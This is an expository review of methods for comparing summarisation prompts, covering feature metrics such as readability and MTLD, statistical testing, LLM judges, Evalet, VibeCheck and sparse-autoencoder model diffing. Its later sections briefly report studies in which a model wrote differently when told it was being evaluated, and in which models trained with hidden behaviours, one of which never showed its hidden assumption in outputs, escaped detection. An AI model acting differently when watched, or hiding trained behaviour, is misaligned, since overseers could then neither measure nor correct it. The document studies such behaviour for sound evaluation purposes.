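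The formula agrees only moderately with readers. In *Readability Reconsidered*, Belem, Glenn and colleagues (2025) compared it with human labels on five datasets and found absolute rank correlations of 0.32 to 0.58. The correlation was lowest for scientific-paper summaries, which averaged 66 words, about the length of the news team's summaries. People most often gave wording as the reason for their labels, but they also mentioned examples, depth and topic, which the formula can't measure.

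Cachola, Khashabi and Dredze (2025), in *Evaluating the Evaluators*, found an even weaker correlation of 0.29 on 60 summaries of scientific papers. Readers gave one summary 4.05 out of 5 for reading ease, but most readability formulas rated it college level or harder. The summary used the term "acute respiratory distress syndrome" but explained it as a very serious lung disease. A change in average complexity is therefore good evidence that a prompt has changed the length of words or sentences, but much weaker evidence that readers will find the summaries easier.

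**Formality** is the most doubtful of the six. Awesum uses a score called MTLD, the measure of textual lexical diversity. A program reads the text word by word and tracks the number of different words divided by the number of words so far. This ratio starts at 1 and falls as words recur. When it reaches 0.72, the program counts one "factor" and starts again from the next word. The words left over at the end count as a partial factor:

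$$\text{partial factor} = \frac{1 - \text{ratio}}{1 - 0.72}$$

The score is the number of words divided by the number of factors, averaged over a forward and a backward pass.

A 60-word summary may not contain enough repetition to complete even one factor. If 48 of its 60 words are different, the ratio ends at 0.80, the partial factor is 0.71, and the score is 84, or Standard. With just three more different words, 51 in total, the ratio is 0.85 and the score is 112, or Formal. *PSI-Bench* (2026), an evaluation of chatbots that play patients with depression, applies MTLD only to conversations with at least 100 tokens from the patient, because the score is unstable for very short texts. Lee and colleagues also acknowledge this problem.

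Even a stable score wouldn't measure formality, because a lively match report can use many different words, while a court order may repeat the same legal terms in every line. *Do LLMs produce texts with "human-like" lexical diversity?* (2025) lists repetition as one of seven dimensions of lexical diversity, so MTLD doesn't fully measure diversity either. *It's How You Ask* (2026), a study of gender-associated wording in requests to language models, treats a similar ratio of different words as a sign of complexity. It measures formality separately with the F-measure, which rises with nouns and adjectives and falls with pronouns and verbs. The news team should probably use the F-measure, or at least rename Awesum's feature "vocabulary variety".

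**Sentiment** scores come from a program called VADER, which looks up each word in a list of words that people have rated for emotional tone, then adjusts for patterns such as negation. It is fast and gives the same text the same score every time. But it measures the tone of the words rather than the writer's attitude, so a neutral report of a murder trial will probably score as negative. Comparing two prompts on the same articles reduces this problem, since grim subjects affect both prompts' average scores.

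**Faithfulness** is the share of the article's most frequent names and dates that also appear in the summary. A program finds dates and the names of people, organisations and places in both texts, and merges near-identical ones. It ranks those in the article by how often they occur and takes as many from the top as the summary contains. If the summary contains fewer than three, the program usually takes the article's top five instead.

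Suppose a summary reports that a court in Leeds convicted Anna Reed of defrauding Norbank, when it acquitted her. If Leeds, Reed and Norbank are the article's three most frequent names, this false summary scores 1.0, the same as a true one. Adding an invented fourth name would lower the score only to 0.75, which is still Good, and adding a real but minor witness would lower it just as much. A team could reasonably use the score to measure how well a summary covers the main names.

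Lee and colleagues justify the method partly by its "reasonable alignment with human judgment", but the work they cite gives little support for this. *SummaC* (2021) compared methods for spotting news summaries that are inconsistent with their articles. A simple check for names that appear in the summary but not in the article scored 56.8%, where guessing would score 50%, and the best method scored 74.4%. Awesum does the opposite, checking for names in the article that are missing from the summary, so it is probably even worse at catching invented details. The simple check processed about 56,000 documents a minute, compared with 433 for the best method. But the best method would still need less than three minutes for the news team's 1,000 summaries.

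**Naturalness** had no established metric, so Lee and colleagues derived one from human and model summaries of 599 articles. They used a program to turn each sentence into a tree that shows which words depend on which. The average tree depth was 3.5 or less in 247 human summaries and 97 model summaries. A classifier trained on tree depth and sentence length distinguished human from model summaries with 99.6% accuracy on 300 test texts. The researchers then used the classifier's weights to combine these measurements into a score that is higher for shallower trees and shorter sentences. The 99.6% accuracy applies to the classifier, not the score, which is a much simpler weighted average. The score may also be out of date, since newer models write differently.

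**Length** is the word count. Awesum calls everything under 100 words "Short", so the first prompt's average of 70 words and the second's 64 would get the same label. The news team would need its own range, which Awesum lets users set with a slider.

### From features to a map

Awesum first runs a plain baseline prompt on the dataset and measures the features of every summary. The features have very different scales, so in raw units a difference of 15 words would count 50 times as much as a difference of 0.3 in sentiment. Awesum therefore standardises each feature by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation. If length has a mean of 75 words and a standard deviation of 15, a 60-word summary gets a value of −1 for length. The six standardised values make up the summary's feature vector.

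Standardising gives every feature the same weight, however important or reliable it is. Vocabulary variety affects the distance between two summaries as much as length does. Sentence length counts roughly twice, because it affects both complexity and naturalness.

Users can spot targets that may conflict, such as high complexity and high naturalness, from a chart of the correlations between features. But these correlations are computed across different articles under one prompt, so they don't show what another prompt could achieve. For example, if court reports get long, complex summaries and match reports get short, simple ones, length and complexity will be correlated, but a user can still ask for summaries that are long and simple.

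An algorithm called OPTICS then groups summaries with similar feature vectors. It finds regions where many vectors lie close together, so the user doesn't have to choose the number of clusters, and it sets aside isolated vectors as noise. Awesum highlights the cluster closest to the user's targets, and the user can read that cluster's summaries and add the best ones to the prompt as examples. This works only if the baseline prompt has already produced some summaries of the desired kind.

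The cases at the centres of the clusters become the validation set, on which Awesum tries each new prompt before a final run on the whole dataset. This makes each trial quick and covers several kinds of summary, but it has three weaknesses as a way of choosing test articles:

- The clusters show how the baseline prompt's summaries differ, not how the articles differ. A court report and a match report may both get short, simple, neutral summaries and end up in one cluster, although a new prompt might fail on only one of them.
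- OPTICS discards outliers. Live blogs and corrections may well be among them, and these are articles on which a prompt is especially likely to fail.
- The centres are typical cases rather than random ones, so the usual standard errors don't apply to them.

The news team could keep the clusters but draw a few articles at random from each one and from the outliers, then weight each group by its size to get a proper stratified sample.

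Awesum reduces the six dimensions to two with kernel PCA so that it can show the summaries on a screen. This mostly places similar summaries near each other. The same rule can place new summaries, so outputs from every prompt appear on one map. But the method compares only the directions of the feature vectors and ignores their lengths. For example, a summary one standard deviation above average in complexity and one below in length gets the same position as a summary two above and two below, if both are average in the other features. This happens even if only one of them meets the target. Awesum also moves overlapping dots apart, so the map is approximate.

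The comparison plot uses this map to show the effect of a new prompt. A green bubble encloses the ideal examples, a light grey one encloses the old prompt's summaries of the validation articles, and a dark grey one encloses the new prompt's. If the new prompt is better, the dark grey bubble should be closer to the green one than the light grey bubble is. A curve joins the old and new summaries of each article. It is yellow if the summary has moved closer to the examples, purple if it has moved away, and grey if the change is small. Thicker curves represent larger clusters.

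A simpler plot has a separate scale for each feature, with the target range in green and a dot for every validation summary. It is probably more useful for revising a prompt, because it shows which features fall outside their target ranges. But it can't show how many summaries meet all the targets at once. If 80% of summaries meet each of three targets, anywhere from 40% to 80% could meet all three, so the team should count those summaries separately.

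### Movement that comes from chance

Lee and colleagues describe one summary per article and prompt and don't mention repeats, so each curve in the comparison plot mixes the effect of the new prompt with sampling noise. In the news team's first table, the difference between two repeats has a standard deviation of about ten words, which is more than half the standard deviation between articles. Many dots would move noticeably if the team ran the same prompt again.

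Users who look mainly at the worst summaries are especially likely to be misled. A summary that was far too long partly by chance will probably be closer to the target on the next run, whether or not the prompt has improved. The news team can check for this by plotting an A/A test of the baseline prompt, or reduce the noise by averaging the feature vectors of several repeats before plotting.

Repeats also show whether a prompt makes the outputs more consistent. *Robust Length Prediction* (2026) generated 16 outputs for each of 500 inputs, eight with a fixed system prompt (instructions the model receives before the user's request) and eight without. The system prompt usually reduced the average length and often reduced the variance between repeats. If a website has room for only 80 words, the smaller variance could matter as much as the shorter average.

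### The teacher example and the practitioner review

Lee and colleagues demonstrate Awesum with Alice, a middle-school teacher who wants summaries of sports news that appeal to teenagers. She describes this goal to a built-in chatbot, which recommends a level for each feature. She wants more energetic summaries, so she changes the sentiment target to positive. Awesum highlights the closest cluster. She reads some of its summaries and picks two as examples.

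Alice then writes her prompt in separate boxes for the persona, context, constraints, examples and data. The persona is a teacher trying to interest students in sports news. After the first run, the dark grey bubble is still far from the green one, and the dots show that complexity and length are outside their ranges. She rewrites the instructions for both with the chatbot's help. Most of the validation summaries move toward the examples, and a run on the whole dataset confirms the result. The demonstration shows how the parts fit together, but success here means only that the summaries matched the chosen features, not that teenagers would like them.

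Four practitioners also tried Awesum: a science correspondent for the *New York Times* and researchers in ecology, language technology and sociology. Each had three 20-minute sessions, one for an introduction, one for writing a prompt for a goal of their own, and one for an interview. All four wrote a prompt that did well according to Awesum's own displays, and their comments were mostly positive.

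The review had no control group, so it can't show that the tool's users would have done worse with a spreadsheet or by reading a few summaries. The paper also reports no independent ratings of the final summaries. The correspondent would have found the interface hard to learn without someone to explain it. The correspondent also said that trusting a summary would mean checking every claim in it, which would defeat the purpose of the tool.

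Two participants used Awesum in ways its designers hadn't expected. The language-technology researcher told the model to be a primary school teacher writing for children, but also to be as academic as possible, and used the features to see which instruction it followed. The sociologist changed the persona from "reporter" to "editor" and looked for changes in complexity and formality. Features suit such experiments because they show what changed without requiring anyone to decide which summary is better.

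### Testing feature differences statistically

Awesum's plots don't show whether a difference is larger than chance would explain. *How Frontier LLMs Adapt to Neurodivergence Context* (Gupta and Buryi, 2026) compares prompts by similar features but estimates each difference with a standard error. Gupta and Buryi gave 24 requests to two models, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, under three conditions. The first had no system prompt. The second had a system prompt describing a neurodivergent user, such as someone with ADHD, autism or dyslexia. The third added instructions to structure the answer, break tasks into steps, avoid advising the user to hide their traits, and acknowledge the user's experience before giving advice. With four user profiles, this made 576 outputs.

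For each feature, Gupta and Buryi fitted a mixed model with terms for the condition, the model and the request. The coefficient for the condition is the estimated prompt effect, averaged over the two models.

| Feature | Description only | Description and instructions | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens | +38.8 | +83.8 | 13.8 |
| Headings | +1.57 | +2.24 | 0.27 |
| Words per numbered step | +6.0 | +12.6 | 2.2 |
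| Share of lines in bullet lists | Not reported | +0.002 | 0.02 |

With the full instructions, answers were about 84 tokens longer (95% interval about 57 to 111) and had about 2.2 more headings. The share of lines in bullet lists hardly changed, although the instructions had suggested lists. A single score for "structure" would have hidden this difference between headings and lists.

The standard errors are probably too small, for two reasons. Without a system prompt, the four user profiles make no difference, so the 192 control outputs come from only 48 different requests, each sent four times at temperature 0. The mixed model also doesn't allow for the instructions affecting some requests more than others. Averaging the outputs for each request and analysing the 24 differences would solve both problems. The effects of the full instructions on tokens and headings are about six and eight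 standard errors, so they would remain significant even if the true standard errors were twice as large, but the 39-token effect of the description alone would not.

Gupta and Buryi conclude that the models made structural changes rather than cosmetic ones. But the instructions asked for headings, so the extra headings mainly show that the models followed instructions. No neurodivergent readers took part, and some might well prefer shorter answers with shorter steps.

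The description alone produced about 70% of the extra headings but barely changed how often the models encouraged users to hide their traits, as rated by two LLM judges. Only the explicit instructions reduced that encouragement, by more than a third. A team that measured only headings and length could have concluded that describing the user was nearly enough.

Testing more features also raises the chance of a false alarm. If a new prompt changes nothing and the team tests six independent features at the 5% level, the probability of at least one significant result is 1 − 0.95⁶, or about 26%. *How Human-Like Are Large Language Models?* (2026) describes a way to test whether results based on 67 linguistic features are stable across prompt templates. With that many features, about three would be significant at the 5% level by chance.

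Holm's method corrects for this. With six features, the smallest p-value must be below 5%/6, the next below 5%/5, and so on until one fails. Gupta and Buryi use the method only for the comparisons within each feature, so it doesn't correct for the number of features they tested.

A new prompt may also change features nobody meant to change. *Personalized to Persuade* (2026) varied the warmth of a chatbot's answers and how closely they were tailored to the user, to see how this affected persuasion. The answers' length and reading ease also changed, so the researchers couldn't separate their effects from those of warmth and tailoring. Similarly, a request to write for newcomers may make the news summaries longer, and readers might then dislike the length rather than the simpler style. The team should therefore measure every feature after each change, including those it didn't mean to affect.

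*Can LLMs Control Readability?* (2026) tests instructions separately and together, with five prompts for Arabic essays. One has no explicit reading level, one only names the level, one controls the grammar, one controls the vocabulary, and one controls both.

The news team should also state the desired style explicitly instead of relying on the style of the prompt. In *It's How You Ask*, the style of the request explained at most about 8% of the variance in any measure of the response's style. The prompt's style may still have small side effects. *Cost Transparency of Enterprise AI Adoption* (2025) found that polite prompts were associated with outputs about 14 tokens shorter on average.

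### When a feature becomes a target

Lee and colleagues emphasise that features are guidance, not targets. They cite Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good one once people aim for it. Readability formulas show how this can happen. The summary with 60 words, 3 sentences and 102 syllables has a complexity of 57. Splitting each sentence in two gives 6 sentences of 10 words and lowers the complexity to 47. This moves the summary from College to High School without changing any words, and careless splits could make it harder to read.

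Tanprasert and Kauchak (2021), in *Flesch-Kincaid is Not a Text Simplification Evaluation Metric*, tested this with the Flesch-Kincaid grade level, a related formula that estimates the US school grade needed to read a text. They inserted a full stop at a random place in every sentence of a text simplification system's output. The grade fell from 5.0 to 1.4, so the broken text appeared much easier to read.

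They also checked two metrics that compare the text with human references. One hardly changed, and the other fell from 0.237 to 0.195. A second metric offers only partial protection, because adding full stops to 10% of the sentences would have made this system the best of those tested on all three metrics.

Lee and colleagues argue that the problem has little effect on Awesum, because language models don't split sentences unless someone tells them to. But prompt writers who want simpler text often tell them to. In *Iterative Prompt Refinement for Dyslexia-Friendly Text Summarization Using GPT-4o*, Bhojwani, Kain and Xu (2026) asked for sentences of under 15 words, common words and the active voice, and compared the results with those of a plain prompt on the same 2,000 news articles. When a summary fell short of the target Flesch score of 90, the software sent the model the summary's score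 and asked for a simpler version, up to four attempts.

About 650 summaries passed on the first attempt, and most passed within four, but the corrections may have helped less than they appear to. Each attempt is a new random draw, so if the corrections did nothing and every attempt had the same 32.5% chance of passing, about 79% of summaries would still pass within four attempts. The comparison is unfair because the plain prompt had only one attempt per article. A fairer test would regenerate the failed summaries with the original prompt and count how many passed.

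The reported scores are also questionable. Bhojwani and colleagues print one sample summary with a Flesch score of 88, but it has 41 words, five sentences and about 66 syllables, which gives a score of about 62 by the formula. If the software made similar errors elsewhere, far fewer summaries may have met the target. Checking a few scores by hand takes minutes and would catch an error this large before it affected thousands of summaries.

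Bhojwani and colleagues also found that summaries that needed three or four attempts tended to drift from the intended meaning. Repeated attempts to reach the target score may have caused this, although these articles may also have been harder to summarise. They recommend stopping after two attempts and acknowledge that a Flesch score of 90 has no clinical basis as a threshold for readers with dyslexia.

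Training a model on a feature could make the problem worse, because training gives the model many more chances to find ways of raising the score than a person gets by revising a prompt by hand. *RephQA* (2025), for example, describes a training method for public health answers that rewards a Flesch-Kincaid grade close to 6 and few professional terms.

Target ranges reduce the pressure somewhat. If the news team wants a complexity between 10 and 40, a summary at 12 counts the same as one at 35, so the team gains nothing by making the text simpler once it is in that range. The team can also keep one measurement out of the revision process and use it only as a check. The number of difficult words would work well, since Belem and colleagues found that it agreed with readers about as well as the Flesch score did on most of their datasets. If complexity falls but the number of difficult words stays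 the same, the new prompt has probably just shortened the sentences, and an editor should read some of the summaries before adopting it.

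## Language models as measuring instruments: scoring features and finding new ones

The news team can't use a formula to check whether a summary is age-appropriate for ten-year-olds, or whether its account of a fatal accident is empathetic. An editor could assess both by reading, but not for 1,000 articles and two prompts. Evaluators therefore often use an LLM judge, which reads each output and scores it. A judge can measure almost any feature someone can describe, but it also makes errors, and some of them don't average out over many outputs.

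### From a criterion to a score

The evaluator writes a criterion and a scale. For each article, software sends the judge these instructions and the summary, and the judge returns a score. One instruction that Lee and colleagues tested gave a one-line definition of sentiment and asked for a single digit from 1 (negative) to 5 (positive). The average of these digits over all articles measures the prompt in the same way as an average word count.

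In *PEEM* (Hong, Lee and colleagues, 2026), a judge scores each response from 1 to 5 on six criteria, such as coherence and conciseness, and writes a short rationale for each score. With GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, each evaluation cost about $0.002, so the news team could score 2,000 summaries for about $4. A rationale can help an editor notice that the judge has misread something, but it may not reflect what determined the score.

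Vague criteria produce imprecise measurements. *PROMPTEVALS* (Vir, Shankar and colleagues, 2025) collects 2,087 prompts shared by developers and 12,623 criteria that GPT-4o drafted from them. One prompt asks for at most five highlights from a financial table, in a business-neutral tone. A program can count the highlights, and a judge can assess the tone. But the researchers reject "the highlights should be specific" as too vague to measure. The news team could replace "age-appropriate" with two yes-or-no questions: does the summary explain every word a ten-year-old is unlikely to know, and does it leave out graphic descriptions of injuries?

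### An early test of consistency

In 2024, Lee and colleagues tested whether a judge gives the same summary the same score every time. They had GPT-3.5 score 599 summaries ten times with identical instructions and calculated the variance of each summary's ten scores. They also compared scoring with no definition of each criterion, a simple definition and a detailed one. The table gives the average variances for scores on a scale from 1 to 5.

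| Criterion | What changed between scores | Temperature 0 | Temperature 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | Nothing (ten identical runs) | 0.057 | 0.334 |
| Sentiment | The definition | 0.192 | 0.222 |
| Readability | Nothing (ten identical runs) | 0.025 | 0.191 |
| Readability | The definition | 0.104 | 0.160 |

For sentiment, scores varied between identical runs with a standard deviation of about 0.24 points at temperature 0 and 0.58 points at temperature 1. At temperature 0, changing the definition caused more than three times as much variance as rerunning the judge. At temperature 1, it caused less variance than rerunning the judge, so those figures don't show any effect of the definition beyond sampling noise.

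That is a good reason to keep judges out of a tool like Awesum, which displays individual summaries. Random variation matters much less for an average. Over 1,000 summaries, even a variance of 0.334 would add less than 0.02 points to the standard error. A new definition is a bigger concern because it might raise or lower nearly all the scores together. GPT-3.5 is now several generations old, so the exact figures are mainly of historical interest.

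### Errors that more articles don't remove

More recent evidence suggests that the choice of judge matters far more than random variation between runs. Messing analysed three judges' safety ratings of 141 responses from four models, including Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.1. He used a mixed model to divide up the variance in the average safety score.

| Source | Share of variance in the average |
|---|---|
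| Choice of judge | 43.8% |
| Differences between responses in the same hazard category | 20.8% |
| Judge and response together | 16.7% |
| Judge and wording of its instructions together | 12.4% |
| Any other source | Under 5% each |

The three sources that involve the judge add up to about 73%. When Messing left out each judge in turn, their share stayed between 68% and 83%, so the result does not come from one unusual judge. Repeats accounted for less than 0.5%. About 94% of the ratings were "safe", and the judges disagreed mainly about borderline cases, such as whether a refusal was adequate. Ratings on a criterion with fewer borderline cases would probably depend less on the judge.

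Why averaging removes some errors and not others is easier to see if judge *j*'s score for summary *i* is split into parts:

$$s_{ij} = t_i + b_j + d_{ij} + e_{ij}$$

Here *t_i* is the score that careful readers would give on average. *b_j* is the judge's general bias, such as a tendency to score everything too generously. *d_ij* is the judge's particular misreading of this summary, and *e_ij* is random variation between runs. Suppose the judges' biases and misreadings are independent of one another and average zero. With *N* summaries, *J* judges and *K* runs per judge, the variance of the error in the average is then

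$$\frac{\sigma_b^2}{J} + \frac{\sigma_d^2}{NJ} + \frac{\sigma_e^2}{NJK}$$

Adding articles reduces only the second and third terms. Suppose the standard deviations are 0.3 points for the bias, 0.5 for the misreadings and 0.6 for the random variation. One judge scoring 100 summaries then gives a typical error of about 0.31 points. Increasing the number of summaries to 1,000 lowers the error to about 0.30, while using three judges on 100 summaries lowers it to about 0.18.

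The usual error bars leave out the bias, so they become more misleading as the data grow. Messing showed this with 4,676 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two chatbot answers. He treated the average over three judges and five wordings of their instructions as the true value, then calculated ordinary 95% intervals from one judge and one wording. The intervals worked reasonably well with 100 comparisons, but with 2,000 they contained the true value only 78% of the time, because the extra data had narrowed each interval around one judge's biased average.

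Comparing two prompts with the same judge avoids part of this problem. If the judge scores every summary 0.3 points too high, the bias cancels when the two prompts' scores are subtracted. But a bias towards a style of writing doesn't cancel if one prompt produces that style more often. Suppose the judge gives higher scores to summaries that open with a dramatic sentence, and only the second prompt produces such openings. The judge will then overrate the second prompt on article after article, and a larger test will make the false improvement look more certain.

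### Checking the judge against people

Only people can establish how far the judge's scores are from readers' opinions. The news team doesn't need people to label everything. It can use the judge on all *N* summaries and have editors label a random *n* of them, then correct the judge's average by the average disagreement:

$$\hat\mu = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} J_i + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(H_i - J_i)$$

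*J_i* is the judge's label for summary *i* and *H_i* is the editors' label, with 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure. Suppose the judge passes 82% of 1,000 summaries. In a random sample of 100, the judge passes 13 that the editors fail and fails 3 that the editors pass. The average of *H_i* − *J_i* in the sample is (3 − 13)/100, or −10 percentage points, so the corrected pass rate is 72%.

The correction removes the bias but adds uncertainty. In this example, the standard error is about 3.9 points, compared with about 4.5 from the editors' 100 labels alone, so the judge has saved very little labelling. If the judge had disagreed with the editors on only five of the 100 summaries, the standard error would have been about 2.5 points, and matching that with human labels alone would take more than 300. A judge that makes few errors is much more useful than one that makes many, even when the average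 size of those errors is known.

To compare two prompts, the editors should label both summaries of each sampled article without knowing which prompt produced which. If they label only the first prompt's summaries, they can't detect a style bias that affects only the second's. They also need a shared definition of the criterion, since readers in Goyal and colleagues' study often disagreed about which summary was best.

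Using several judges also helps, as long as they make different mistakes. In the Chatbot Arena data, a single judge's scores from 1 to 5 matched individual human votes 67.0% of the time. Averaging scores across three judges and five wordings of their instructions raised agreement to 72.5%. When judges picked a winner directly instead of scoring each answer, agreement rose only from 68.3% to 69.6%. On the safety items, Messing projected that three judges with three wordings each would halve the standard error at nine times the cost. Using all five wordings and eight repeats would reduce it by only another 5%, at 120 times the original cost.

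Agreement between judges is weaker evidence than agreement with people. In Hong and colleagues' tests, the rankings from four judge models had pairwise correlations of 0.68 to 0.85. But judges can agree because they share a bias, and two judges with identical rankings may still pass very different shares of the summaries. Messing's method can detect disagreement between judges, but he notes that identifying the right one requires human labels or items with known answers.

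### Scoring parts of an output

If a language model gives a summary 3 out of 5 for age-appropriateness, an editor still has to reread the summary to find out what lowered the score. Evalet, a tool that Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) describe in *EVALET*, has a language model judge short passages and label what each one does. In their example, an explanation written for a young child describes T cells (a type of immune cell) as "shooting their special microscopic guns". The model labels this passage as personification, which is good for engagement, and as war-related imagery, which is bad for age-appropriateness.

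Evalet works in five steps:

1. **Extract fragments.** The model reviews the whole output and picks out every passage that is relevant to the criterion.
2. **Label the function.** It analyses each passage and describes its role in a short phrase that doesn't depend on the topic.
3. **Rate the function.** It marks each function as positive or negative for the criterion. The output's score is the share of positive functions.
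4. **Cluster the functions.** Software converts the phrases from all outputs into embeddings and groups the similar ones. A language model names the groups, and the software then combines them into broader ones.
5. **Correct the judge.** The user marks functions that the model should rate positively, rate negatively or ignore, and runs the evaluation again with these examples.

The news team might find that "the fraudster Anna Reed" in one summary and "the killer driver" in another both belong to a cluster called "presents an unproven accusation as fact". The two passages share hardly any words, so a phrase search would probably miss the link. The team could use the share of summaries with this function as a feature metric for comparing prompts. The second step is difficult. Most of the models Kim and colleagues tried gave labels tied to the topic, so they chose Claude 3.7 Sonnet, whose labels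 were more general.

In a test on passages where people had marked errors, Evalet's extraction step found 90% of the marked sentences, compared with 84% for a judge that scored the whole text first and picked out passages afterwards. But only about 61% of the sentences Evalet selected were ones people had marked. In another test, on pairs of responses, Evalet's score picked the one people preferred 80% of the time, compared with 76% for whole-output scores. Some of its mistakes came from counting every function equally, so a trivial flaw weighed as much as a serious one.

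Ten practitioners then had 15 minutes with Evalet and 15 minutes with a version that used whole-output scores to look for faults in 100 short horror stories or advertisements and in the judge's evaluations of them. They listed an average of 3.4 problems with the evaluations when using Evalet, compared with 2.3 when using whole-output scores. These were cases where a participant disagreed with the judge or thought it inconsistent, and the study doesn't report an independent check of whether the participants were right.

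Evalet didn't help participants find more faults in the texts themselves. They listed 2.7 on average with Evalet and 3.6 without it, a difference that was not statistically significant. They were more confident that they could act on the faults they found with Evalet, but some said they lost sight of the overall structure. Their corrections to the judge worked somewhat more often with Evalet for advertisements (77% against 73%) but less often for horror stories (25% against 38%). Evalet made them add whole fragments as examples, even when only a few words were relevant.

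The study used outputs from one model, GPT-4o-mini. It is reasonable evidence that fragments make a judge easier to check, but it did not compare competing prompts, so it doesn't show that Evalet helps people choose the better one.

### Finding features nobody listed

All these methods need someone to name a criterion first. But a new prompt may change something nobody thought to measure, such as how often the summaries end with a moral. Discovery methods search for differences between two sets of outputs.

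*VibeCheck* (Dunlap, Mandal and colleagues, 2024) does this for pairs of models. It defines a "vibe" as a scale on which two texts can differ, such as from formal to friendly. The system first shows GPT-4o a random sample of 20 inputs with both models' outputs, five inputs at a time, and asks it to propose such scales. The system then keeps the scales that come up most often.

Two judges then compare the outputs on each scale for a larger set of inputs. Each judge sees every pair twice, in both orders, because judges sometimes favour whichever text comes first. If the answer depends on the order, that judge's result counts as a tie. The combined result *v* is 1 if model A's output is higher on the scale, −1 if it is lower and 0 for a tie. The average over the set *D* of inputs is the separability score:

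$$\text{sep}(v) = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x \in D} v(x, y_A, y_B)$$

VibeCheck drops a scale if the judges' agreement on it, measured by Cohen's kappa, is below 0.2, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. It also drops scales with a separability score within 0.05 of zero. The remaining scales go into two statistical models. The first predicts which language model wrote an output, and the second predicts which output people prefer. VibeCheck keeps scales that fail to predict preference, but the second model shows how much each one matters. VibeCheck then collects the cases where the first model predicted authorship wrongly, asks GPT-4o for new scales that would explain them, and repeats the process, usually for three rounds.

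The 0.05 cut-off is not a test of statistical significance. Suppose the news team uses VibeCheck on two equally friendly prompts, and the judges see a difference on about half the articles, in a random direction each time. With 100 articles, the score would reach 0.05 in one direction or the other about half the time. With 1,000 articles, it would do so only about 2% of the time.

Dunlap and colleagues tried the system on Chatbot Arena conversations in which Llama 3 70B competed with GPT-4 or Claude 3 Opus. It found that Llama's answers were more humorous, used more formatting and commented less on ethics. On new conversations, ten scales discovered by the system identified which output was Llama's with 80% accuracy, compared with 72% for a fixed list of ten common traits. The discovered scales predicted which answer people preferred with about 61% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing,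 but the fixed list did about as well.

An earlier study had 200 people compare answers from GPT-3.5 with answers written by humans, and found ten differences. VibeCheck also found eight of them, though some matches were loose. It missed that GPT-3.5 sometimes made up facts and that its answers stuck more narrowly to the question. A model given only a question and two answers may well be unable to detect an invented fact in one of them.

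In a test on summaries of CNN and *Daily Mail* articles, a task like the news team's, VibeCheck found that the model Command X wrote clearer introductions and conclusions than TNLG v2 and gave more specific examples. Its top scales identified which model wrote a summary 71% of the time and predicted preferences 61% of the time, but those preferences came from LLM judges rather than readers.

Dunlap and colleagues tested VibeCheck only on different models and human writers. The same method could compare prompts, but two prompts for one model will often produce more similar texts, so the differences may be harder to find. The researchers warn that the inexpensive judges they used were often wrong, and that a second run can find different scales.

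### Searching with sparse autoencoders

A language model can propose only the differences it detects in a small sample. Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, instead check tens of thousands of possible features at once. A language model internally represents each token of a text as a long list of numbers. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that rewrites this list as a combination of a few items from a very large dictionary. Many of these items match recognisable concepts, such as mentions of dogs or casual slang.

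The researchers ran the texts through Llama 3.3 70B and used a dictionary of about 61,500 labelled items. This model doesn't need to be the one that wrote the texts. For each item, software calculates the share of texts in each set that activate it and subtracts one share from the other. It then ranks the items by the difference. A language model relabels the top 200 items and condenses them into at most ten statements. An LLM judge then checks how common each described property is in each set.

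To test whether the method recovers known differences, Jiang and colleagues had GPT-4o rewrite 500 chatbot responses in each of 13 tones. They compared the method's top five items with the intended tone, giving 1 point for the same meaning, 0.5 for a related one and 0 for an unrelated one. The average score was 0.8 for the tones and 0.75 for film descriptions from different genres. The method identified the casual tone as slang and informal speech. For the imaginative tone, an item about groups gathering to share stories got no points.

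The rewritten responses resemble outputs from different prompts, because only the instruction changed. But changing the tone of a whole text has a large, obvious effect, while revising a summary prompt may have a much subtler one.

Jiang and colleagues also compared prompts directly. They gave Gemini 2.5 Flash 2,000 programming problems, with and without a system prompt that told the model it was being evaluated. With the system prompt, the share of answers in which the judge found structured thinking was 19 percentage points higher, and the share with formal definitions in an academic tone was 18 points higher. Nobody knew the true differences in advance, so this test shows that the method can produce plausible differences between prompts, but not how many it misses.

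In the model comparisons, this method found larger differences than two approaches that used only language models, and those approaches cost two to eight times as much. In *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing*, Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026) improved both kinds of method and found that they performed about equally well overall. They ran the methods on two models' responses to 1,000 real user messages, then tested the proposed differences on 500 new messages.

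Part of the disagreement may come from the measure of success. Jiang and colleagues used the difference in how often the judge found a property in each set. Kempf and colleagues object that this combines two things, which they measure separately:

- **Frequency** is the share of test inputs on which the judge sees the proposed difference in either direction.
- **Accuracy** is the share of those inputs on which the difference goes the way the method predicted.

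Suppose one proposed difference appears on 10% of articles and always goes the predicted way, while another appears on every article but goes the predicted way only 55% of the time. Both give a net difference of 10 percentage points. The first might be a serious fault on one type of article, while the second is a slight tendency that few readers would notice.

Kempf and colleagues also tested two models that had been deliberately trained to have a known behaviour. One gave risky financial advice. Both methods detected that it gave harmful advice, a finding with an accuracy of 100% but a frequency of only 3.4% (17 of the 500 test messages). Only the method based on language models detected that this model's responses were much shorter, averaging 68 tokens instead of 496. A simple word count would have shown this, so the news team should run its existing feature metrics before searching for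 new ones.

The other model had learned to assume that the user was a woman, and neither method discovered this. The researchers then found that the model had never expressed the assumption in its responses to these messages, so no method that reads only outputs could have found it from those responses.

The two methods also describe differences at different levels. When a newer version of a Gemini model used more tables, the language-model method described the change as the use of tables to organise information, while the sparse autoencoder identified the vertical bars and hyphens that draw them. An editor would find the first description more useful, but the bars and hyphens are easier to count.

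All of Kempf and colleagues' tests compared models rather than prompts. Two related methods are even less suited to comparing prompts because they need more than the generated text. *BehaviorBox* (2025) uses the probabilities that two models assign to the same words, and *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) compares two models' internal representations.

### Testing a difference after finding it

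If the news team tested 61,500 features at the 5% level, about 3,000 would be significant by chance even if the two prompts were identical. These chance differences can also look large. Suppose 10,000 independent features each have a 10% chance of appearing in a summary under either prompt. With 500 summaries per prompt, the standard error of each difference is about 1.9 percentage points, and the largest apparent increase will typically be about seven points.

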